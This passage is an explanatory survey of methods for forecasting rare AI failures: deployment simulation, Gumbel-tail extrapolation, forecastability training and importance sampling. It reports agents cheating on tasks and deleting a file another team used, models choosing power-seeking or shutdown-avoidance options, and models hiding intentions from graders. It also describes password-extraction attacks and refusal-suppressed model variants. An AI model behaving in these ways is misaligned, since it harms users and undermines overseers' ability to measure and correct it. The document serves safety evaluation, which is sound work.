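A forecast can go wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, which distorts *p*(*x*), or because people's conversations have changed since the old model, which distorts *P*(*x*). After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues could separate the two errors. They first reran the model on openings from its own real conversations. Apart from chance, any gap between these replies and the ones it had given to users must come from the simulated environment. They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies on two sets of conversations, one from its own users and one from GPT-5.2's. The environment is the same for both sets, so this gap comes from the change in conversations.

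Most of the largest errors came from the environment, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Errors from the environment can partly cancel the other errors, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

This is fairly good news for the method, since engineers can fix a simulation but can't stop users from changing. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model on different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since addressed this. A developer can also look for environment errors before release by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model and checking whether the results match the known rates. This check would not reveal errors that affect only the new model.

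The rate of a typical misbehavior in the conversations varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation. Williams and colleagues had drawn their openings from a long period and concluded that the most recent weeks might have worked better. A measured failure rate can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same, so a safety case should give the dates of the conversations used to measure it.

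Realistic tests are hardest to build for agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by running programs, editing files and sending requests over a network. A single task can involve hundreds of these actions, and the result of each depends on what the files and services contain at that moment. Testing an unreleased model on live systems would be realistic, but it could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

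Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools, drawing on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated continuations side by side to identify the real one. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks this way, its rates of misbehavior were close to the real ones. The simulation for its successor, GPT-5.5, showed more misbehavior in most categories.

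### Replaying public conversations

Only the developer has the private logs, so an outside auditor needs another source of conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of anonymized chats from 2023 and 2024 by people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their chats published. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

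Forecasts from the WildChat replay were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for those from recent private conversations. The WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given way in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that the forecasts were weakest for technical and agentic misbehavior, where today's use differs most from the 2023 chats.

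OpenAI's graders read the model's private reasoning as well as its reply when checking for the misaligned behaviors, but outsiders usually can't see that reasoning. Without it, the average error for these behaviors rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor with no help from the developer could therefore estimate many rates to within a factor of about three, which is enough to tell a common problem from a rare one but seldom enough to rank two similar models. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so the replay may work less well for other companies' models.

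### What the simulation can miss

Williams and colleagues calculated the audit's detection threshold of about 0.003% for their sample of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. They assumed that the audit would detect any new kind of misbehavior that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. They wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of them, which allows 0.5% for each. A misbehavior expected to occur 20 times has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, so the threshold is 20 in 700,000, or one in 35,000 (0.00286%).

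Researchers found no new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's conversations. But if a service handles a billion single-reply conversations a day, a misbehavior with a rate just under the threshold could still occur more than 28,000 times a day.

The threshold also depends on how many examples the audit needs to detect a pattern. If it needed 100 instead of ten, the threshold would be about six times higher. There is little evidence that ten are enough. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, when the behavior first appeared. They call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behavior.

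Before release, an auditor has only simulated replies, which can underrepresent a misbehavior. In the GPT-5.4 simulation, calculator hacking appeared at one twenty-first of its actual rate. If a new misbehavior with an actual rate of one in 35,000 were underrepresented to the same degree, 700,000 simulated replies would contain about one example.

OpenAI gives one in 200,000 messages as the lower limit for measuring how often a behavior occurs. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none, so the estimate would be very rough.

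More conversations would lower these limits but would not solve the problem of new abilities and tools. Williams and colleagues caution that their good results across the GPT-5 series are not evidence that the method would still work after a jump in abilities or tools. Graders can detect some misbehaviors, such as stating something the model identified as false in its reasoning, only if they can read that reasoning. If future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, graders will miss these cases both before and after release, so the forecasts could still look accurate.

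### Ordinary use and selected scenarios

A model can fail far more often on the challenging prompts than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed hateful content in response to 5.7% of the challenging prompts on that subject, but in only 0.039% of ordinary replies, about 150 times less often. No fixed factor converts one rate into the other. On requests for help with non-violent crime, the failure rate on challenging prompts fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4, while the rate in ordinary use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues fitted a curve to earlier models' results to estimate one rate from the other, and for this category it predicted 0.7 per 100,000.

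The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, also reports rates on selected scenarios. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes one case in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Some estimates are imprecise. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

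Like the success rates of red-team attacks, these percentages are not forecasts for ordinary use. If Gray Swan added 25 scenarios in which no agent cheats, every score would halve even though the agents had not changed. Converting the 0.8% score into a rate for real use requires knowing how often real tasks offer a similar chance to cheat. If one task in 1,000 does, and the agent takes that chance equally often, it will cheat in 8 tasks per million. If one task in 20 does, the agent will cheat in 400 per million. The test is better suited to comparing agents given the same chance to cheat, and the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained by imprecision.

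### Claims a forecast can support

A safety case can use deployment simulation to claim that a known, fairly common misbehavior will stay below a stated rate, provided that it leaves a margin for error. Fifteen of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate. Multiplying every forecast by four would have covered the actual rate for all the misbehaviors except calculator hacking. With that margin, the forecast of 15.9 per 100,000 replies for help with violent wrongdoing supports a claim like: "In ChatGPT conversations like those of recent weeks, without attached files, our grader will find such help in fewer than 64 of 100,000 replies." The factor of four comes from a single release and would not have been enough for a behavior that depends on a badly simulated tool.

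The developer can also predict change, such as "this model will produce more hateful content than the last one." A forecast of a large rise is a good reason to investigate or delay a release, even though it may be a false alarm. The case for relaxing a safeguard because of a forecast fall is weaker, given GPT-5.2's sexual content and GPT-5.4's calculator hacking.

If the audit finds nothing new, the developer can claim that the model probably has no unknown misbehavior more common than about one in 35,000 replies. This claim requires a sample as large as OpenAI's, a realistic simulation, and an audit that notices a misbehavior when the sample contains ten examples of it. The audit cannot rule out misbehavior that occurs once in ten million replies. It also cannot show how bad the worst replies will be, because the graders count mild and terrible cases the same.

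## Extrapolating from near-failures to failures not yet seen

A count of failures doesn't show how close a model came to failing. A test of 1,000 prompts without a failure gives the same upper bound on the failure rate, 3 in 1,000, whether every prompt was perfectly safe or a few had a 1% chance of causing a failure. Jones and colleagues measure these near-failures and use them to forecast how risky the worst prompts will be in deployments up to 900 times larger than the test.

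*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that realistic tests can't measure rare failures, and that deliberate searches for failures don't show how probable those failures are. Extrapolation is an attempt to learn about rare failures from the realistic prompts that came closest to producing them.

### How the forecast works

The procedure, which Jones and colleagues call the Gumbel-tail method, has five steps. All logarithms are natural ones.

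1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). Higher scores mean greater risk.
3. Take the ten highest scores and give each a survival probability, the estimated share of all prompts that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score gets 1/1,001 and the tenth highest gets 10/1,001.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points: log(survival probability) = *a* × score + *b*. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
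5. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, where *n* is the number of prompts in deployment.

Setting the survival probability to 1/*n* in step 4 and solving for the score gives

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The original paper mistakenly prints this formula with −*b* instead of +*b*. The forecast score *Q* converts back to a probability as *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

The double logarithm in step 2 keeps the forecast probability from exceeding 100%. A rising straight line through the probabilities themselves would eventually pass 100%, but the score has no upper limit. It is −2.6 for a prompt that fails one time in a million, 0.4 for one that fails half the time, and 4.6 for one that fails 99% of the time.

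Suppose the most effective of 100 prompts elicits a harmful answer one time in a million, and the most effective of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. The score rises by 0.405 when the number of prompts increases tenfold. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase adds another 0.405.

| Best prompt in | Score | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
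| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 (1.7%) | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 (6.5%) | forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures. The misprinted formula would put the forecast for 100,000 prompts at 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

We can expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central theorem says that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three shapes, whatever distribution the draws came from. One shape, the Gumbel distribution, arises when the tail thins out roughly exponentially,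 and an exponential tail is a straight line on the plot in step 4. The other two arise from heavier tails, such as power laws, and from some tails with a hard upper limit.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three applies to a language model. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training. A model's prediction error falls along a regular curve as developers train it for longer, and trying more prompts is also a kind of search for a better result, so it may follow a similar curve. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but evidence that it works has to come from tests. In a plain-language summary, Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. The comparison also suggests how the method could fail, since a lake can have a layer where the temperature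 suddenly drops.

The ten highest scores cover one factor of ten in rarity, from the top prompt to the tenth, however large the test is. Going from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 extends the line by two more factors of ten, and going to a billion would extend it by six. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to deployments of that size, but they tested it over at most three factors of ten.

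### Three measures of deployment risk

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* prompts in a deployment. In the example, it is 1.7% for 100,000 prompts. This measure matters most when someone can find the worst prompt and reuse it. An attacker who sent that prompt 60 times would have nearly a two-in-three chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, so it counts only prompts that produce the behavior routinely, not by rare chance. The point where the line reaches the threshold gives the forecast. In the example, about one prompt in 2.6 million would have more than a 10% chance of eliciting the harmful answer.

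Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of the *n* prompts once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

For the 100,000 prompts in the example, the aggregate risk is about 12%, seven times the worst-query risk, because thousands of prompts with tiny probabilities add to the total. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to fail. A safety case that claims something will not happen even once needs to measure aggregate risk.

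### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast whether Anthropic's models would reveal dangerous chemical or biological information. For each of 19 topics, a model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out one piece of information. The researchers removed prompts that already contained the answer, then split the rest at random into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, so they could check every forecast against the deployment's actual worst prompt. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training.

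Estimating a one-in-a-million probability by sampling would take millions of answers per prompt. For most tests, the researchers instead chose one harmful sentence in advance and calculated the exact probability that the model would write it, which takes a single pass through the model. These probabilities understate the real risk because the calculation doesn't count answers that give the same information in a different word order.

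They compared the method with a log-normal forecast, which estimates the extremes from a bell curve fitted to the scores of all the test prompts. They measured average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts these into multiples.

| Quantity | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Behavior frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 19-fold | 330-fold |

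The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 47-fold, which implies that the 28% of forecasts outside that range were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these errors concern sentences the model was extremely unlikely to write. In absolute terms, the average error was below two percentage points.

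The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of cases, and the log-normal forecast did so in 72%. This may be the most useful result for a safety argument. The log-normal forecast relies mostly on ordinary prompts, so it is a typical-case prediction extrapolated to the tail. Increasing the test from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average error from about 100-fold to about 22-fold, but reduced the log-normal forecast's by less than a fifth.

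In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled between 100 and 500 full answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the key information. The average error in worst-query risk was only about 1.5-fold. The method is meant to catch cases where no test prompt succeeds more than half the time but some deployment prompt does, and it predicted 75% of them.

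Jones and colleagues also tested behavior that nobody was trying to provoke. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The gap was smaller in the cases where a forecast matters, when no instructions in the test had produced a bad choice. There the average errors were 14 and 18 points. The two methods were about equally good at forecasting averages over several questions. A model's choice between two printed options may also be a poor guide to what it would do in a long task.

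Angell and colleagues later used a related approach to predict the worst of a set of unseen prompts. They randomly split the 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests from their study, estimated the elicitation probability of each prompt in a 30% test set, and accurately forecast the worst of the other 70%, which stood in for deployment. The deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set. Each request had 25 wordings, so almost every request appeared in both sets, and the test was very unlikely to miss a whole topic.

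The forecasts can also guide a search for weaknesses. Jones and colleagues considered a team with a fixed budget that could use a cheap model to write many attack prompts or an expensive one to write fewer. The forecasts correctly predicted the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the results differed by more than a factor of 100. After release, a developer could track the highest elicitation probability so far and update the forecast as it rises, which might give some warning before the first failure.

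### Why the line usually predicts too much

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces the errors in these forecasts to two assumptions: that the tail stays straight all the way out to the size of the deployment, and that the test includes the kinds of prompts that will be riskiest in deployment.

Even if both hold, the forecast tends to be too high. The method assumes that about one prompt in 1,000 would beat the highest of 1,000 test scores, but the true rate depends on which prompts happened to be in the test. It might be one in 300 or one in 5,000, and its average on the plot's logarithmic scale is about one in 1,800. The tenth-highest score is much closer to its assumed position, so the line climbs too quickly, and the error grows the further the line is extended. For a deployment 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast is as high as it should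 be for a deployment 460 times larger than the test.

This fits the finding that the method overestimated the worst prompt about two-thirds of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, described overestimation as erring on the side of safety. Schwarzer and Niekum now warn against relying on it as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of points in the fit, the size of the deployment and the shape of the tail. They also derive corrections that remove this bias exactly.

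Chance errors in a single forecast are larger than the bias. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated them for a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891. On a perfectly straight tail, the typical (root-mean-square) error is equivalent to misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of 25. No rule of this general kind using the same ten scores could bring that factor below about 10. A safety case that relies on such a forecast should therefore give a range, which the original method doesn't supply.

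A curved tail also causes error. The forecast is too high if risky prompts become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

### Clusters that the test missed

The most dangerous error occurs when a rare kind of prompt is much riskier than the rest and the test happens to contain no prompts of that kind. Schwarzer and Niekum call the resulting shortfall the occupancy term.

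Suppose one prompt in 20,000 belongs to such a cluster, perhaps requests in an unusual format that the safety training never covered. Suppose also that the model gives the harmful answer to these prompts half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including none of them. A deployment of 100,000 prompts will include about five, and has a 99.3% chance of including at least one.

If the other prompts behave as in the earlier example, the forecast for the worst prompt is still 1.7%, but the true figure is 50%. The forecast aggregate risk is 12%, but the true risk is above 90%. The ten points can still lie exactly on a line, because they describe only the ordinary prompts. Fitting a better curve won't correct the forecast if the scores of ordinary prompts don't help predict the scores of prompts in the cluster.

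By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need 60,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one from this cluster. One high point among ten would change the line's slope without showing how bad the rest of the cluster is. A tester who suspects a particular cluster can use importance sampling, which means adding more such prompts and reweighting the results. A backdoor is an extreme case of a hidden cluster because its trigger may never occur in ordinary traffic.

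This error was unlikely to appear in the tests by Jones and colleagues, because for each topic a single model wrote all 100,000 prompts from the same instructions, and the researchers divided them at random. Real users' prompts are more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven openly available models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one case, chosen for its large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

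The direction of the error also depends on what someone is forecasting. On WildChat prompts, forecasts of the longest reply tended to be too high, so a developer can't assume that a bias found for one behavior will carry over to another.

### Training a model whose failures fit the line

Schwarzer and Niekum's response is to change the model so that the forecast fits it. Their procedure, forecastability training, starts with a large collection of prompts and repeats these steps:

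1. Split the collection at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment.
2. Fit the line to the highest test scores and forecast the highest deployment scores.
3. Measure the forecast error.
4. Adjust the model slightly to reduce that error, and draw a new split.

The quantity that training minimizes is

loss = the sum, over the highest deployment scores, of *w* × (forecast score − actual score)²

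The sum covers only scores beyond the range of the test set. The weights *w* make each factor of ten in deployment size count equally, so the forecast has to work for moderate deployments as well as the largest. A separate penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behavior. The new splits matter because a model trained on one fixed split learned to fit those particular prompts, and its forecasts for other prompts remained poor.

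In the first experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a system prompt containing a password and an order never to reveal it. Most prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract the password, but about one in 300 ended in a string of characters that a computer search had optimized to break the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords that the model had not seen in training, forecastability training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Training the model only to keep the password secret and correcting the forecasts afterwards without changing the model each cut it less than sixfold.

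The second experiment used a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping on traps. Most grids had no traps, but about one in 650 was full of them. Forecastability training had no clear advantage by itself. It reduced the squared error 14-fold, compared with 15-fold for ordinary training to do the task well. After a simple correction to the forecasts, the reduction was 52-fold with forecastability training and 26-fold with ordinary training. Forecastability training also left the agent with a better worst case.

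Both experiments included a hidden cluster by design and tested the trained models on new examples of the same kinds of prompt or grid. Schwarzer and Niekum's method also requires scores from deployment-sized collections during training. A developer can use it against a rare kind of attack if the training collection includes that kind, but the experiments give no evidence that it would help against a kind of attack nobody has collected.

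### A straight tail can be high

If a model's best prompt in 100 succeeds 10% of the time and its line has the same slope as in the earlier example, its best prompt in 100,000 would succeed about 51% of the time. This tail is just as predictable as the one that reaches 1.7%, but far more dangerous. Safety training that lowers all the scores in proportion makes the model safer, but a forecast that was too low before training can still be too low afterward.

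Training for predictability alone can make a model worse, because raising the ordinary scores is one way to make them consistent with the extreme ones. In a version of the password experiment with a fixed split and no protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore blocks any change to a prompt's score that would make that prompt riskier. With this rule, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as when they trained the model directly not to leak the password.

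A drop that large makes the improved forecast harder to interpret. Training had also reduced the spread of the scores, which shrinks forecast errors even if the tail is no straighter. On a harder version of the password game, the squared error fell 185-fold, but when the researchers restored the original spread, the error was five times worse than before training. They treat this check as a diagnostic, since spread can reasonably be adjusted for in more than one way and lowering the risk is valuable in any case. Still, the check suggests that much of the improvement came from making failures extremely unlikely.

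They also developed a gentler version that limits how far the scores can move or bunch together. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold on the harder password game and 3.2-fold on the toxic WildChat prompts, and most of this improvement remained after the adjustment for spread. These gains are modest, since a 3.2-fold cut in squared error makes a typical forecast slightly less than twice as accurate. But the results are better evidence that training can straighten a tail, because the model changed very little. In earlier attempts on the WildChat prompts, both the main method and direct safety training had ruined the models' ability to reply.

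Training against a score may lower the score without removing the behavior. In the password experiments, the score covered only the first piece of the reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where it appeared only after the first piece, and the trained model leaked it in none. By the 3/*n* rule, that result supports a leak rate below about one in 2,700 for this mix of prompts. The probabilities in the forecast are many orders of magnitude smaller than that bound.

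## Sampling deliberately for rare failures

The Gumbel-tail method forecasts rare failures from prompts that nearly caused one. A tester can also look for the failures themselves in the places where they seem most likely, and then correct the count for having looked there. This is importance sampling, which corrects the count as follows:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × the sum, over *n* tests, of *f*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

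*P*(*x*) is again prompt *x*'s share of real use, and *Q*(*x*) is its share of the test. *f*(*x*) is 1 if the model failed and 0 if it didn't. If a prompt is 5,000 times more common in the test than in real use, a failure on it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and the model fails on 1% of these prompts and on no others. Its overall failure rate is then one in a million. A random test of 10,000 prompts would include about one encoded prompt and almost certainly no failure. So the tester draws 5,000 prompts from ordinary use and 5,000 encoded ones, and sees about 50 failures. Encoded prompts make up half of this test but only one in 10,000 prompts in ordinary use, so the tester gives each failure a weight of 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million,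 with a standard error of about 14%. Random testing would need 50 million prompts to find as many failures.

### Failures that the sampler never visits

Now suppose the model also fails on 10% of prompts in a rare dialect, which appears in one prompt in 100,000. This adds another one in a million, so the true failure rate is two in a million. The 5,000 ordinary conversations have only a 0.5% chance of including one of these dialect failures. The other 99.5% of the time, the estimate stays near one in a million, and nothing in the results shows that half the failures are missing. If a dialect failure does turn up, it has a weight of 2 and the estimate jumps to about 200 in a million. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is right, but almost every repetition gives an estimate that is too low.

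Without the ordinary half, the test would contain no dialect prompts, and more testing would not correct the estimate. Importance sampling only works if *Q*(*x*) is above zero wherever the model might fail. Mixing in ordinary prompts meets this condition, but if 5,000 ordinary conversations show no failures of other kinds, the 3/*n* rule only supports an upper bound of 6 in 10,000 for those kinds, which is 600 times the estimated rate. Importance sampling can therefore measure a suspected kind of failure very precisely, but it bounds unsuspected kinds about as loosely as ordinary testing would.

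The ideal sampler would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Building it would require already knowing all the failures, so every practical method approximates it. The methods also differ in whether they treat the prompt or the model's answer to a fixed prompt as random.

### When the prompt is random

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of the problem small enough to check. They tried to estimate how often a random input would make a language model produce one chosen token (a word or piece of a word). They used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, which always chose the most likely next token. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as English words in no particular order or fragments of computer code.

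They ran about 4.3 billion random strings through each model to find the true probabilities, and picked target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could then use only about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

One of Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods scores every token by how much it pushes the model towards the target, and draws high-scoring tokens more often. It treats each position in the string separately, so it misses combinations of tokens that matter only together. The other method takes a random walk, changing one token at a time and favoring changes that raise the target's score. They adapted it from a program that attackers use to find prompts that break a model.

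On the four-layer model, the random walk's typical (root-mean-square) error was about fivefold, compared with about 14-fold for guessing the same probability for every target. The simpler sampling method did better on the one-layer model, and Wu and Hilton suspect that interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimation method if the tester can compute the ratio *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). Human red-teamers usually can't supply this ratio, because nobody knows *Q*(*x*), how likely they were to think of a particular attack. Even with an automated attacker, the tester needs a formula for *P*(*x*), how common each prompt is in real use. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by generating the inputs themselves, but testers have no such formula for real conversations.

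In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to school mathematics problems. "Five nines" means being right 99.999% of the time. They turned nine problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, giving about 100,000 variants of each, and tested three models. Failures clustered strongly. In a problem about a juggler's golf balls, about 82% of the failures by OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one case, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

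The method locates failures over ten rounds of sampling. It starts with random variants, then in each later round favors the names and numbers that appeared in the previous round's failures. The final sampler also includes between 10% and 50% ordinary draws, so that every variant remains possible.

For one template and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this method reached the same precision as random sampling with 156 times fewer tests. No other combination of model and template gained more than about 17-fold, and a few gained nothing. The 156-fold gain also depended on taking the majority vote of 16 answers to each question. With four votes, the gain on the same template was about 1.1-fold. Voting removes most errors caused by random variation in the model's answers and leaves the questions that the model consistently gets wrong, which are the only ones the sampler can target.

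These savings may be hard to reproduce on an unfamiliar task. Kim and colleagues had already collected answers to all the variants, so they knew the true failure rates. They counted a saving only for settings where at least 98 of 100 repeated confidence intervals contained the true rate. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't check this. For combinations with no failures in a million tests, they used the exact binomial interval, which has an upper end of 5.3 in a million.

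### Estimating a failure without finding one

Every method so far gives an estimate of zero unless it finds at least one failure. Finding one can be impossible even when the probability is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-digit binary number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces one particular number, but the outputs behave as if they were random, so the probability of getting that number is about one in 2²⁵⁶.

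The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to use a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer, in a similar way. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and calculating it doesn't require finding an input that activates all 20. But if the features are always active together, the true probability is 1%.

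Wu and Hilton tested a modest version of this idea. They recorded the activations just before the model's output on about 65,000 random inputs, and split each record into a part especially important to the target token and a remainder. They then combined every first part with every remainder, as though the two were unrelated, to get 4.3 billion artificial records. If a failure needs two unusual conditions that each occur once in 10,000 runs, 65,000 runs will contain several examples of each condition but probably none with both. Recombining the records can still give an estimate of the failure's probability.

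This method beat random sampling but not importance sampling. On the four-layer model, its estimates were typically off by a factor of about nine. Using many more samples helped only up to a point, which showed that much of the error came from assuming independence.

How to score such estimates turns out to matter a good deal. Wu and Hilton used

score = *r* − ln(*r*) − 1

where *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate, and lower scores are better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero has no finite score, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities.

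Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer estimating a real failure rate has no true probabilities to fit such a curve to. Their scoring rule gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty, and has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. The rule is still proper, meaning that nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than their honest estimate.

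They also introduced a new activation-based method and tested it on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. When the rule penalized errors in both directions about equally, the new method beat all the older ones, including importance sampling, on the one-layer and four-layer models. When the rule penalized underestimates much more, the new method did worse than Wu and Hilton's recombination method, which tends to overestimate. Underestimates are usually the worse error in a safety case, but this result may not favor recombination in general. Its overestimates come from an assumption that was false for the three tiny models, and the same assumption could produce underestimates in another model.

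### When the answer is random

A tester who fixes the prompt can estimate its elicitation probability instead. Angell and colleagues do this by sampling answers from an unsafe variant of the model and reweighting them. They make the variant by partly removing an activation pattern associated with refusing requests. If the variant writes a harmful answer that the original model is 10,000 times less likely to write word for word, that answer counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The tester can calculate this ratio directly because both models output an exact probability for each token.

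The variant must be unsafe enough to fail often but still similar to the original. If it's too different, it mostly writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, and the estimate depends on a few samples with large weights. Angell and colleagues balance these two requirements by adjusting three settings: how strongly to suppress refusals, how much of the original model to blend in at each token, and how many tokens to generate before switching to the original. Blending in the original also ensures that the variant can write anything the original can.

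Estimates from 1,000 reweighted samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples for the same harmful request. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for estimating the probability of flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless leading questions.

However, 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm a probability much below one in 10,000, and the comparison left out every request for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The reweighted estimates of one in 8 million for Llama-3.1-8B's answer to the original question about xenophobic attitudes, and 5 in a trillion for another request to Microsoft's Phi-4, are therefore unchecked. For the latter request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, which may only mean that the unsafe variant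 wrote nothing the judge considered harmful. A reworded version of that request had an estimated elicitation probability of 14%.

In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri published Logit Path Extrapolation, which also uses an unsafe variant but doesn't reweight its answers. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a numerical score called a logit. Pernice and Aranguri blend the logits of the two models:

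blended logits = *α* × original logits + (1 − *α*) × unsafe logits

Researchers blend a model with an unsafe variant of it, where *α* = 0 gives the unsafe variant and *α* = 1 gives the original model. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request and plot the logarithm of that rate against *α*. Where compliance is below 50%, the points lie roughly on a straight line, which they extend to *α* = 1 to forecast the original model's rate. If a blend at 0.5 complies 10% of the time and one at 0.6 complies 1% of the time, each further step of 0.1 divides the rate by ten, and the forecast for the original model is one in a million. The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the rate falls only fivefold per step after 0.6, the original model complies about 16 times as often as forecast.

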